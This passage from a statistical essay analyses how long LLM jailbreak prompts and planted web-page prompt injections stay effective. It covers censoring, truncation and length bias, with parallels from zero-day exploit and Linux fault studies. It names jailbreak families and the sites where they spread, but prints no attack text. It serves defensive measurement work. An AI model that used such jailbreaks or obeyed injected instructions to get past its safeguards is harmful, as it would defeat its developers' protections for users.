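The November safeguard might not have affected someone who kept calling the June version there. A prompt from the Basic family could have kept working until that version was retired, 750 days after the family was first seen, provided that neither company changed the version or blocked the prompt some other way. The prompt's lifetime to patch would then be right-censored at 750 days, because the version was retired before the prompt was patched.

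For a developer who switches to each new dated version on its release day, the patch date is exactly 6 November, and the Basic family's lifetime from first sighting is 302 days. Only users of the ChatGPT website need an interval, because OpenAI could have changed the model behind it at any time between the two dated versions. The safeguard might have come with OpenAI's September release, two months before the November version. Most of the prompts were written for the website, so an interval is right for them, but the tests that produced the interval were run on the developers' versions.

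## Archived copies of JailbreakChat and first use known only to precede a date

The tests on dated versions of GPT-3.5 limit when a prompt stopped working. Archived web pages give only the latest possible date of its first use. If a copy saved on 26 February shows a jailbreak, people first used it on or before that day. An earlier copy that doesn't show it can't set the earliest possible date, because people may already have been using it somewhere else. That date is still ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

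Knowing only the latest possible date of first use can still help a lot. Suppose the only record of a prompt is from researchers' visit to a website on 7 May 2023. If an archived copy of the site from 26 February already lists the prompt, its latest possible first use moves back by 70 days. The archive doesn't help with the Basic family, because Shen and colleagues found one of its prompts on Reddit on 8 January.

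### 188 copies of one website

JailbreakChat was a website where people uploaded jailbreak prompts. The site published the prompts after a brief vetting, and logged-in users could vote on whether they worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* reconstructs the site's history from 188 copies that the Internet Archive saved between 26 February and 27 December 2023. Each copy includes the vote counts for every jailbreak. The researchers dropped prompts that needed several turns of conversation and prompts without a marked place for the harmful question, which left 76 jailbreaks.

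The Internet Archive saved several copies on some days and none on at least 117 of the 305 days. The researchers filled the gaps by assuming that each jailbreak's vote count changed at a constant rate from one copy to the next.

If a jailbreak is missing from one copy and present in the next, someone posted it between the two dates. Jailbreaks in the first copy have no earlier copy to compare with, so the series doesn't show when they were posted. The paper's reference list cites a copy from 20 February, which could make the latest possible first use six days earlier for any jailbreak it shows. The site's data also included a timestamp for each jailbreak. If that is the upload time, it dates the posting even for jailbreaks in the first copy, but a jailbreak may have been used before it was posted.

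### The day of peak votes

*JailbreaksOverTime* counts a jailbreak as appearing on the day it received the most net votes (votes for minus votes against), not the day it was posted, and ignores all earlier votes. The researchers describe this peak as the moment a prompt "goes viral".

This suits their purpose of testing detectors on a realistic stream of attacks. They drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day, about 3,000 in all. On average, half of the draws imitate novice users, who pick a jailbreak with probability proportional to its total net votes. The other half imitate experienced users, who follow whatever is gaining votes fastest that day. A prompt with few votes would seldom appear in real traffic, so leaving it out until it became popular affects the test very little.

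However, the peak is nearly always too late to use as the start date of a lifetime. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on 10 March, it receives the most votes on 20 April, and the developer patches it on 30 April. It lasted at least 51 days, but the peak-day rule gives only 10. If the developer had patched it on 15 April, the rule would give a lifetime of minus five days.

The rule also shortens some lifetimes far more than others. A jailbreak that peaks the day after someone posts it loses one day, whereas one that spreads slowly can lose months. Popularity may bring a jailbreak to the developer's attention. If so, peaks would tend to fall shortly before detection, and the calculated lifetimes would be short no matter how long people had already been using the prompts.

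The latest start dates are the most doubtful. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, when it had 79 prompts, but *JailbreaksOverTime* describes its 76 prompts as first appearing throughout the year. If both are right, a jailbreak with a September start date is an old prompt that received a late burst of votes.

### How far public sightings trail use

The date a prompt was posted on a website is a late estimate of its first use. Shen and colleagues found that, across the prompt families they studied, prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Even the Basic family, which spread further than any other, took about a month to get from its first subreddit to other subreddits and Discord.

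The lag was much longer for the Anarchy family, which reached websites 109 days after Discord and Reddit 142 days after Discord. Someone who searched only Reddit would have dated its start to about 23 August instead of 3 April, and its span would have appeared to be at most 17 days instead of 159. Someone who searched only websites would have found a span of at most 50 days.

Subtracting 23 days from every website date would correct the average for families like these, but Anarchy's start would still be 86 days too late. The average also leaves out jailbreaks that never reached a website, and users sometimes try to keep prompts off websites by asking others not to share them. The 23-day average measures only the delay between two sightings, so the delay between first use and a website posting is longer.

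The lag also does not apply to later prompts. From September 2023 on, websites supplied more than 75 percent of new jailbreak prompts. The two newest large families, Narrative and Exception, appeared only on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, so the postings there were their first sightings.

### One record, several lifetimes

Take an invented record for a jailbreak that appears in the first of the 188 copies, and suppose that the developer detects it on 27 March 2023. First use lies between 30 November 2022 and 26 February 2023, a window of 88 days. Measured to detection, the lifetime depends on where in the window the analyst places the start:

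| Assumed first use | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| 26 February, the latest possible | 29 days |
| 13 January, the middle of the window | 73 days |
| 30 November, the earliest possible | 117 days |

Using the middle date as the start ignores what the analyst knows about lifetimes in general. If short lifetimes are more common than long ones, a late start is more likely than an early one.

Suppose that lifetimes follow an exponential curve with a mean of 60 days, and that the jailbreak was equally likely to start on any day in the window (a flat prior, in statistical terms). The probability of a lifetime of t days is then proportional to exp(−t/60) for t between 29 and 117. The average is

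29 + 60 − 88/(e^(88/60) − 1) = 62.6 days.

Without the release date, the average would be 29 + 60 = 89 days, because under a constant hazard a jailbreak that has lasted 29 days lasts another 60 on average. The last term is the reduction from ruling out lifetimes over 117 days.

The record's average lifetime is 48 days if the assumed mean is 20 days, and 70 days if it is 200. Since the mean is what the analyst wants to estimate, they repeat the calculation until the assumed mean and the result agree, as Turnbull's algorithm does with its weights. Starting from 60 days gives 62.6, using 62.6 gives 63.0, and the sequence settles at 63.1. With many records, the analyst would calculate each one's average lifetime and use the mean of those averages as the assumed mean in the next round.

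Treating the 63-day figure as an exact lifetime would make the final estimate look more precise than it is. The possible lifetimes for this record have a standard deviation of 24 days, and there is a 48 percent chance that the jailbreak lasted more than 60 days. One remedy is multiple imputation, in which the analyst draws a random start date for each record from its distribution, fits the curve, repeats this many times, and adds the variation between the fits to the usual standard error. The analyst can also include the uncertainty directly in the likelihood.

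### The doubly interval-censored likelihood

Victor De Gruttola and Stephen Lagakos published this likelihood in 1989. They were studying the time from HIV infection to AIDS in people whose infection date was known only to lie between two blood samples. Jailbreaks present the same problem when first use is known only to lie between a release date and the date of an archived copy, and the patch between two tests.

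Let first use fall between dates a and b, and the end between dates c and d. If first use was on date s, the record says that the lifetime is between c − s and d − s, which has a probability of S(c − s) − S(d − s). Since s is unknown, the analyst averages over all its possible values:

L = ∫ w(s) × [S(c − s) − S(d − s)] ds, with the integral running from a to b.

Here w(s) is the density of first use within the window, before the analyst takes the end into account. If the end date e is exact, the expression in brackets becomes f(e − s).

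*Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a study of how long people infected with the coronavirus keep testing positive, uses the same formula with a sum over days instead of an integral. It assumes that infection was equally likely on every day in the window, so the weight is the same for every day and does not affect which curve fits best.

The terminology varies a little. Groeneboom (2023), in *Estimation of the incubation time distribution*, calls data singly interval-censored when the infection is known only to fall within an exposure window but the first symptoms have a precise time, and doubly censored when the symptoms are dated only to a day, because the end also has a 24-hour window. By that standard almost every jailbreak record is doubly censored, but a one-day window hardly matters for a lifetime of two months.

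Not knowing when a lifetime started makes estimates less precise, even with the correct likelihood. *Estimation of the incubation time distribution for COVID-19* (2020) treats the observed date of symptoms as the sum of two unknowns, the infection date and the incubation time, which the analyst has to separate (a problem called deconvolution). The error of the paper's smoothed estimate of the incubation curve shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases. With exactly dated lifetimes, it would shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes 5.7 times as many cases instead of four times as many.

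### Why subtracting the windows can mislead

A shortcut is to subtract the windows, which gives a shortest possible lifetime of c − b and a longest of d − a. Turnbull's estimator can then treat the record as an ordinary interval. As with record 5 in the first section, this is correct if the end is exact and the start is equally likely to fall anywhere in its window. The invented record then contributes S(29) − S(117).

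When both dates have windows, the shortcut is no longer exact. If nobody knew the detection date of that jailbreak, but testers found that it worked on 20 March and failed on 3 April, subtracting the windows would give a lifetime between 22 and 124 days, with every value in that range counted equally. But far fewer combinations of start and end dates produce values near the edges. A lifetime under 23 days requires a start on the last day of the first window and an end on the first day of the second, while a lifetime of 60 days is possible with a start on any of 14 days.

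In this case the difference is small because the end window is short. With an exponential curve, the full likelihood gives a best-fitting mean of 62.8 days and the shortcut gives 59.0. It can be much larger when the two windows are similar in length. Suppose that three jailbreaks each started in week 0 or week 1, with equal chances, and each ended in week 2 or week 3. A fourth lasted exactly three weeks. For each of the first three there are four possible combinations:

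| | Ended in week 2 | Ended in week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Started in week 0 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Started in week 1 | 1 week | 2 weeks |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of jailbreaks that last one, two and three weeks. A lifetime of two weeks appears twice in the table, so each of these records contributes ½(p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃), and the likelihood for all four is

[½(p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃)]³ × p₃.

It is largest when p₂ and p₃ are both one half. The median lifetime is then two weeks.

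The shortcut records each of the first three lifetimes as one to three weeks, which gives a likelihood of (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)³ × p₃. The sum in brackets is always 1, so those three records do not affect the estimate, and Turnbull's estimator sets p₃ to 1. The median becomes three weeks, and S(2) is 1 instead of one half. Under the correct likelihood, the four records are 1.7 times as probable with the curve where S(2) is one half as with the shortcut's curve.

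### When use is growing

The flat prior is also an assumption, and for a new product it is probably wrong. If the number of people trying to break a model grows each month, more jailbreaks start late in the window than early.

Suppose that the number of new jailbreaks grows at a constant rate g per day. A start t days before detection is then exp(−gt) times as likely as a start on the day of detection. The exponential curve already contributes a factor of exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard, so the combined factor is exp(−(λ + g)t). Growth therefore has the same effect as a higher hazard on the estimated age of a detected jailbreak. If the number of new jailbreaks doubles every 30 days, g is 0.023 per day. Adding the hazard of 0.017 gives 0.040, and the average lifetime of the invented record falls from 63 to 51 days.

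Growth could also be negative, if interest is highest just after a model's release. The table shows both possibilities, with the exponential mean held at 60 days:

| New jailbreaks per day during the window | Average lifetime of the record |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 30 days | 51 days |
| Constant | 63 days |
| Halving every 30 days | 77 days |

The evidence for ChatGPT favours growth in the number of jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues found fewer than ten from December 2022, compared with an average of 108 a month over the whole collection. But only four of their twelve dated sources have any prompts from that month, and the collection includes nothing from the ChatGPT jailbreak subreddit until February 2023, so some of the apparent growth must come from new places to post. A reasonable analysis would report results for a flat prior and at least one growing prior.

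De Gruttola and Lagakos avoided choosing the prior by estimating the distribution of infection dates from the same records as the distribution of durations. This works if the start windows are narrow and fall on different dates. Jailbreaks in the first copy of a website all share the same window, from the model's release to the date of the copy. These records give almost no information about which part of the window is more likely, so the shape of w(s) has to come from other data, such as dated forum posts.

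### Start dates in software and threat data

Software researchers face the same problem whenever the history of a program begins before their data do. Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, searched every version of the Linux kernel from 2.6.0, released at the end of 2003, to 3.0, released in July 2011. They used automatic checkers and manual review and found 3,146 faults. Of these, 751 were already present in version 2.6.0, so their start dates were unknown. The researchers estimated the average lifetime in four ways:

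| Treatment of the 751 faults | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Treated as new in version 2.6.0 | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| Could have started at any time since January 1999 | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Could have started at any time since Linux 1.0, about ten years before 2.6.0 | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |

Palix and colleagues put the effect of the choice at up to about a year and concluded that the mean was between 2.5 and 3.0 years. The range in their table is a little wider, and their conclusion depends on January 1999, which is only the midpoint between two releases. Still, publishing all four results lets readers see how much the estimated mean depends on the missing dates. Leaving out the 751 faults gave the lowest estimate because faults with a recorded start were fixed sooner than the others. The old faults had already survived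 long enough to be in version 2.6.0, and a later section explains how such samples over-represent long lifetimes.

A start date can also look exact when earlier history is missing. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, measured the time from the code change that introduced a vulnerability to its fix. Many of the vulnerabilities trace back to a single change on 16 April 2005, when Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, moved the kernel's code to a new system for recording changes and chose not to bring the old history with it. Any flaw already in the code therefore appears to have started that day.

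In all six kernel versions that Przymus and colleagues studied, the longest time to fix is 7,396 days, or just over 20 years, which is about the time since the kernel moved to Git. For flaws dated to the move, the recorded lifetime is a lower bound that looks like an exact value. Przymus and colleagues describe their start dates as approximations and advise caution with absolute lifetimes. An analyst who took 26 February, the date of the first archived copy of JailbreakChat, as the start date for everything on it would also be recording lower bounds as exact lifetimes.

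Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023) tried to correct such dates in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*. They studied indicators of compromise, which are traces of known attacks that security teams look for on their networks, such as a malicious server's address or a malicious file's fingerprint. Their data from a large company covered 5,789 indicators over 724 days. About 10 percent of the indicators (533) were created before the data began, but the records dated them to its first day, 9 September 2018. The researchers wanted to measure the time from an indicator's creation to its first sighting on the network, and the false dates made this time appear too short.

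They tried two corrections. One used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to adjust for the unknown dates. The other set each creation date to 724 days before the first sighting, reasoning that for the oldest indicators the length of time the data covers is a good guess at the time between creation and first sighting. The two methods gave similar curves, and they adopted the simpler rule.

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both corrections push the unknown cases towards long waiting times. The 724-day rule also gives all 533 indicators the same waiting time, the length of the study, so a study twice as long would have doubled it. The paper is also inconsistent about the consequences, saying in the text that the correction favours monitoring each indicator for a shorter time, but in the summary of the finding that the best monitoring time increases.

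The same data suggest a better way to date first use. In 530 cases, about 9 percent, the first sighting came before the indicator's creation date. Tostes and colleagues explain that once an indicator exists, security teams can search their old logs for it and find earlier attacks. After detecting a jailbreak, a developer could likewise search its stored requests for the same wording and replace a window of months with a date. The search would miss reworded versions and anything older than the logs, so it would still give only the latest possible date of first use, but that date would usually be much earlier than the day someone posted the jailbreak online.

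### Looking backwards from a fixed date

Outsiders can't search a developer's logs, but they can search the Internet Archive. For the web pages with planted instructions mentioned earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* compared 9,676 pages from October 2025 with older copies, each saved within a week of its target date:

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had the instructions |
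|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) |

Comparing archived copies of a page turns an unknown start into an interval. If the page had the instructions in April 2025 but not in October 2024, someone first added them between those dates, unless they had been added and removed earlier. Pages whose copies from 12 months earlier already had the instructions are right-censored, with an age known only to exceed a year.

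The percentages leave out pages without an archived copy, and 1,056 pages had none for the 12-month check. The share of all 9,676 pages that had the instructions at that time is 59 percent if none of the 1,056 had them and 70 percent if all of them did. According to the paper, most of the missing pages were new or short-lived, so the true figure is probably near 59 percent.

The ages also cast doubt on a flat prior. If site owners had added instructions at a steady rate, more pages would have started in the last three months than in the three months before, because some of the older ones would have disappeared by October. Instead, roughly 7 percent started in the last three months and 16 percent in the three months before. A likely reason is that the 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, so one owner's decision could add instructions to hundreds of pages on the same day. Like the 39 prompts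 that one safeguard stopped, the pages are therefore not independent.

An instruction's age in October 2025 is also shorter than its lifetime, because the instruction was still in place. In January 2026 the researchers reloaded the pages whose instructions were in the body of the page, such as in a paragraph or a link. The instructions had gone from 34 percent of them, although a few sites may have shown automated browsers something different. If owners had been adding and removing instructions at equal and steady rates, about as many would have disappeared in the three months after October as had started in the three months before it, which was 7 percent of the whole sample. The two percentages cover different groups, since the January check left out instructions that owners send with a page without displaying them, and these may last longer. Measuring how long instructions last would require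 dating each one's start from the archive and then checking the page until the instruction disappeared.

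## Private and detected zero-day exploits and the bias of detected cases

The web pages with planted instructions were in their sample because the instructions were still in place in October 2025, whereas a developer's list of detected jailbreaks includes a jailbreak only once it has ended. Such entry rules can distort an estimated lifetime more than a missing date does. In research on zero-day exploits, for example, two studies sampled the same kind of hidden software flaw in different ways and found average lifetimes of 6.9 years and 312 days.

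The two figures show how sampling can affect an estimate. They are not forecasts for jailbreaks, because the developer of a hosted model sees every request and a software vendor does not.

### A private stock followed forward

RAND obtained the records of a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them, many of which governments use. RAND calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each one, searching the web and public databases for signs that someone had disclosed the flaw. On 1 March 2016 the exploits stood as follows:

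| Status of the flaw | Exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, in a product the vendor still maintains | 66 | 31.9% |
| Secret, in a product the vendor has abandoned | 13 | 6.3% |
| Public, with a patch or security notice | 69 | 33.3% |
| Public, but not recognised as a security flaw | 6 | 2.9% |
| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 | 3.9% |
| Gone after a routine code revision | 21 | 10.1% |
| Uncertain | 24 | 11.6% |

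A lifetime in this study runs from the day BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting to the day an outsider disclosed it publicly. Vendors often learn of a flaw before the public does, so this end date can be later than detection as defined for jailbreaks.

The survival analysis covers only the 127 exploits that had a recorded start date and whose flaw was either public or still secret in a maintained product. The median lifetime is 5.07 years, with a 95 percent interval of 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter of the exploits lasted 1.51 years or less, and a quarter lasted longer than 9.53. The exponential model gives a mean of 6.90 years, with an interval of 5.39 to 8.84.

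We can work out how many endings the estimate uses from the width of that last interval. For a constant hazard and r endings, the upper limit is about exp(1.96/√r) times the mean. Here 8.84/6.90 = 1.28, which gives r = 63. RAND also plots 63 dead exploits separately, so about 64 of the 127 were still secret. Since the mean is total time divided by endings, the 127 exploits must have been observed for about 63 × 6.9 = 435 years in total.

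Two weaknesses in the records bias the estimate in opposite directions. If the analysts missed a disclosure, they counted a dead exploit as alive, which made lifetimes look longer. BUSBY also withheld 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent ones, because of current operations. Most of these were presumably still secret, so leaving them out makes lifetimes look shorter. If there were 25 and each was two years old, they would add 50 years to the total observed time and raise the mean to 7.7 years.

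### Attacks traced back from disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, started with already disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows programs and looked for earlier attacks. Their employer, the anti-virus company Symantec, had records that linked each flaw to malicious files. It also had a log, begun in February 2008, of the program files that 11 million computers had downloaded. If a file that exploited a flaw appeared in the log before the disclosure date, they counted a zero-day attack and measured its duration from the file's first appearance to disclosure.

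They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. (The dates they list for the 18 attacks average about 360 days, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

| | Private stock | Attacks traced back |
|---|---|---|
| How a flaw enters the data | BUSBY finds it | Someone discloses it |
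| Start of the lifetime | BUSBY finds the flaw | A malicious file first appears in the log |
| End of the lifetime | Public disclosure | Public disclosure |
| Flaws analysed | 127 | 18 |
| Flaws still secret at the close | About 64 | None |
| Median | 5.07 years | 8 months |
| Mean | 6.9 years | 312 days |

Some of the gap comes from the different start dates. A flaw enters BUSBY's records before anyone has written a working exploit, whereas Symantec's log records an attack only when a file reaches a monitored computer. The last three rows of the table also differ because Bilge and Dumitras used a list of flaws dated January 2012, so their study could not include a flaw that attackers were exploiting in 2011 but nobody had disclosed by then.

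Bilge and Dumitras caution that their durations are best read as lower bounds, because their log starts in February 2008. Two of the attacks first appear on 5 and 13 February 2008, so both may be older. One used the flaw that the Conficker worm later exploited, and the other used a flaw that was part of the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. The log's start limits the early cases most, since a flaw disclosed in October 2008 could not have shown more than about eight months of attacks. The ten flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 had lasted 213 days on average, compared with 544 days for the eight disclosed in 2010 and 2011. Stealthier attacks may also have contributed to the increase.

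They name selection bias as the biggest threat to their results, meaning that people who install Symantec's software may differ from other computer users. The data also leave out undisclosed flaws, a separate problem that adding more customers would not solve. Even so, their later summary, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), gives 312 days as the average length of a "typical" zero-day attack.

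### How much a detected-only sample leaves out

To see the size of the effect, suppose that jailbreak lifetimes from first use to detection are exponential with a mean of 90 days, and that first uses are spread evenly over a 180-day study. A jailbreak that lasts t days is detected during the study only if its first use came at least t days before the end. The chance of that is 1 − t/180, which is 94 percent for a lifetime of 10 days, 50 percent for 90 days, and 6 percent for 170 days. It is zero for lifetimes over 180 days.

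In general, let μ be the mean lifetime, A the length of the study and a = A/μ. The share of jailbreaks detected by the close is the average of that chance over all lifetimes:

P = ∫ f(t) × (1 − t/A) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−a))/a, with the integral running from 0 to A.

The average lifetime of the detected cases uses the same weights, with each lifetime multiplied in and the total divided by P:

mean of detected = μ × [1 − 2/a + e^(−a) × (1 + 2/a)] / P.

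For the 180-day study a is 2. Then P = 1 − 0.865/2 = 0.568, and the mean is 90 × 0.271/0.568 = 43 days, less than half the true value. Longer studies do better, but slowly:

| Length of study | Share detected by the close | Mean lifetime of detected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 37% | 25 days |
| 180 days | 57% | 43 days |
| 360 days | 75% | 63 days |
| 3,600 days | 98% | 88 days |

The mean of the detected cases also says very little about the true mean when the true mean is long. The next table keeps the study at 180 days and changes the jailbreaks:

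| True mean lifetime | Share detected by the close | Mean lifetime of detected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 83% | 24 days |
| 90 days | 57% | 43 days |
| 300 days | 25% | 54 days |
| 900 days | 9% | 58 days |

With a constant hazard, the last column can never exceed 60 days, one third of the study's length. A developer whose detected jailbreaks lasted 55 days on average could not tell from that number whether the true mean was 300 days or 900. Knowing the share of jailbreaks detected would distinguish the two, but a list of detected cases doesn't include it.

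The same arithmetic explains much of the gap between 6.9 years and 312 days. Suppose that exploits with a constant hazard and a mean lifetime of 6.9 years start evenly over four years, roughly the span of Symantec's log. By the end, outsiders will have disclosed 24 percent of them, after an average of about 440 days. With 18 cases, the standard error of that average is about 80 days, so 312 is low but not wildly so. A figure of that size doesn't require attackers' flaws to be short-lived, though they may well be, since some of BUSBY's exploits were never used.

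More than half of the exploits in RAND's survival curve lasted longer than four years, and Bilge and Dumitras could not have recorded any lifetime that long.

### False trends over time

Data on detected jailbreaks alone can also make a developer appear to be improving. By the end of the 180-day example, the developer has detected 84 percent of the jailbreaks first used in the opening 30 days, and the detected ones lasted 59 days on average. It has detected 15 percent of those first used in the last 30 days, and these lasted 9 days on average because none could have lasted more than 30. A chart of average lifetime by month of first use would fall steeply even though the hazard never changed.

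Grouping the same jailbreaks by month of detection instead reverses the trend. Those detected in the first month were all under 30 days old and averaged 9 days, while those detected in the final month averaged 59. The rise from 213 to 544 days among the 18 zero-day attacks follows the same pattern. Either chart could persuade a reader who didn't know how the cases were chosen.

RAND's data include a small example of the problem, nine exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders. By 2016, outsiders or BUSBY had disclosed seven of them, after an average of 521 days (1.4 years), and code revisions had removed the other two. RAND compares this average with the overall mean and suggests that it may be an argument for developing exploits in-house. But five of the bought exploits date from 2014 or later, so none of those five could have lasted two and a half years by March 2016. BUSBY would also probably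 have withheld any bought exploit that was still in use.

RAND also plots only the 63 dead exploits and observes that they often died within the first year. The researchers warn beside the plot that it ignores the exploits still alive, but they repeat the observation in the summary without the warning. If exploits with a mean lifetime of 6.9 years had started at an even rate over 13 years, those that died in that period would have lasted only about 3.2 years on average.

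### Putting the undetected cases back

Total time divided by endings, the exponential estimator from the section on half-lives, removes the bias if the records include the jailbreaks that the developer had not detected. For every 1,000 jailbreaks in the 180-day example, the numbers are:

| | Jailbreaks | Days under observation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 568 | 24,360 | 43 days |
| Still undetected at the close | 432 | 26,730 | 62 days |
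| All | 1,000 | 51,090 | 51 days |

Dividing the 51,090 days of observed time by the 568 detected jailbreaks gives an estimate of 90 days, which matches the true mean. Dividing by all the jailbreaks instead gives 51 days, which is too low because it treats the close of the study as the end of every undetected jailbreak. The undetected jailbreaks account for more than half of the observed time but have no observed endings.

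The result follows from the constant hazard. At 1/90 per day, the developer detects on average one jailbreak for every 90 days that jailbreaks spend alive and under observation, whether those days belong to one jailbreak or many. Lillian Ablon, who led the RAND study, makes the general point in her slides that nobody knows what will happen to the exploits that are still alive, and that any estimate of average life has to take them into account.

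But undetected cases can be studied only if someone knows they exist. BUSBY has records of the secret exploits because it wrote those exploits. For jailbreaks, a developer's own files don't contain the corresponding records. Attackers have them, as do researchers who watch attackers' forums and testers who delay reporting the jailbreaks they find.

The estimate also depends on which undetected cases are counted. RAND reports that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of exploits in a year. A constant hazard with a mean lifetime of 6.9 years implies 13.5 percent, and the lower rate would imply a mean of about 17 years. The yearly rates include exploits that code revisions had removed and exploits of unknown status, which enlarge the stock without adding discoveries. The survival analysis excludes both groups, which probably explains part of the difference. RAND also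 took the median of the yearly percentages, which varied widely, instead of pooling the years.

### Estimating from detected cases alone

Data that include only detected cases are right-truncated, because a lifetime appears in them only if it was shorter than the time available for detection. Stephen Lagakos, Leila Barraj and Victor De Gruttola published a method for such data in 1988. They studied people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions and came to researchers' attention only because they had developed AIDS.

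Their idea was to run time backwards. The Kaplan–Meier estimator asks what share of the cases alive just before day t ended on that day. The backward version asks what share of the cases that had ended *by* day t ended exactly *on* it. Detected cases can answer that question if the analyst counts only the ones with enough follow-up. Let tᵢ be the lifetime of jailbreak i and cᵢ the number of days from its first use to the close of the study. A jailbreak with a follow-up of 50 days could never have shown a lifetime of 80, so it has no bearing on how common 80-day lifetimes are. The count for day t is therefore

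n(t) = number of jailbreaks with tᵢ ≤ t ≤ cᵢ.

If d(t) of them lasted exactly t days, the estimate is

F(t)/F(c*) = ∏ (1 − d(u)/n(u)), with the product running over all lifetimes u longer than t,

where F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the share of jailbreaks that end by day t and c* is the longest follow-up in the data.

Six invented detections show how it works. The calculation starts from the longest lifetime.

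| Lifetime | Follow-up | n(t) | Factor | Share ended earlier, corrected | Share ended earlier, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 170 days | 3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 40 days | 90 days | 4 | 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 30 days | 50 days | 3 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 15 days | 150 days | 3 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 days | 20 days | 2 | 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5 days | 60 days | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

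Only three of the six had a follow-up of at least 80 days, and one of those three lasted 80 days. The method therefore gives that lifetime a weight of one third instead of one sixth. The corrected mean is 42 days, compared with a plain average of 30 days.

The correction can go wrong in small samples. If the 80-day jailbreak had been the only one with a follow-up of 80 days or more, its factor would have been 1 − 1/1 = 0, and the other five would have had no weight.

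Larger samples don't remove the more basic limit, which is that the method estimates F(t)/F(170) and not F(t). The longest follow-up is 170 days, so no jailbreak that lasted longer could have been on the list, and the list is the same whether such jailbreaks are rare or make up 90 percent of the total. In the example, two thirds of the jailbreaks that end within 170 days do so by day 40. The share of *all* jailbreaks that last beyond day 40 depends on the unknown factor:

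| Share of all jailbreaks that end within 170 days | S(40) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.93 |

If the share is below one half, the median lifetime is longer than 170 days, and the six records can't rule that out. An analyst can report that jailbreaks detected within 170 days had a median lifetime of 30 days. To estimate the median for all jailbreaks, the analyst needs to know how many went undetected or has to assume a formula for the curve. An assumed formula is a weak substitute for that count. In the earlier table, true means of 300 and 900 days produced detected means of 54 and 58 days, so even with the right formula, it would take a large sample to tell the two cases apart.

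### Sampling what is alive today

The opposite error comes from collecting whatever works on a given day. Suppose that people start using two new jailbreaks every day, one that will last 10 days and one that will last 100. The average lifetime of a new jailbreak is 55 days. On any one day, though, about 10 of the short kind and 100 of the long kind are working. A researcher who tests everything that day and follows it to its end finds an average lifetime of

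(10 × 10 + 100 × 100)/110 = 92 days.

A jailbreak that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to be working on the day of the test, so a sample of the jailbreaks working that day is length-biased. When new jailbreaks arrive at a steady rate, the mean lifetime in the sample is μ + σ²/μ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all jailbreak lifetimes. The bias is therefore larger the more lifetimes vary. For exponential lifetimes, σ equals μ and the sample mean is twice the true mean, 180 days instead of 90.

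The 751 faults already in Linux 2.6.0 are a sample of this kind. Programmers had introduced faults for years before that release and had fixed many of them, so those still present in December 2003 were disproportionately ones that take a long time to fix. This is a reason to expect them to last longer than faults introduced later, even if programmers fixed each type of fault equally quickly in both groups.

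The 180-day example shows both biases. The 43 percent of jailbreaks still undetected at the close have lasted 62 days on average, and under a constant hazard they will last another 90 on average, for a total of 152. The detected ones lasted 43 days on average. Weighting the two means by their shares gives 0.568 × 43 + 0.432 × 152 = 90 days. Using only the detected jailbreaks would therefore underestimate the mean at 43 days, and following only those still undetected at the close would overestimate it at 152.

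Length bias is easier to correct than right truncation, because every kind of jailbreak has some chance of being in the sample. A researcher who knows the complete lifetimes can weight each jailbreak by one divided by its lifetime. In the two-kind example, each of the 10 short-lived jailbreaks gets a weight of 1/10, and each of the 100 long-lived ones gets 1/100. Each kind then has a total weight of 1, and the weighted mean is 55 days.

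The other correction counts only the time after sampling. A jailbreak that was 50 days old when sampled would not have been in the sample if it had ended sooner, so its first 50 days are no evidence about the hazard at young ages. The analyst therefore counts it as under observation only from age 50. If lifetimes are exponential with a mean of 90 days, the sampled jailbreaks last another 90 days on average, so dividing the total time since sampling by the number of endings gives the correct mean. Including the days before sampling would give 180 days.

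This correction requires a first-use date for each jailbreak, unless the hazard is constant, and it provides no information about ages below that of the youngest jailbreak in the sample.

### A median from 59 closed intervals

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed*, provide a current example from software. They work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre and asked how long attackers exploit vulnerabilities before a fix is available. Their tool collects public records, such as vendors' notices and catalogs of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, and takes the earliest dated evidence of each event. On 3 November 2026 it held an exploitation date for 3,756 vulnerabilities:

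| Evidence | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| No dated patch | 3,166 |
| Dated patch, but the exploitation date is a day on which a catalog added a large batch | 135 |
| Dated patch on the same day as exploitation, order unknown | 89 |
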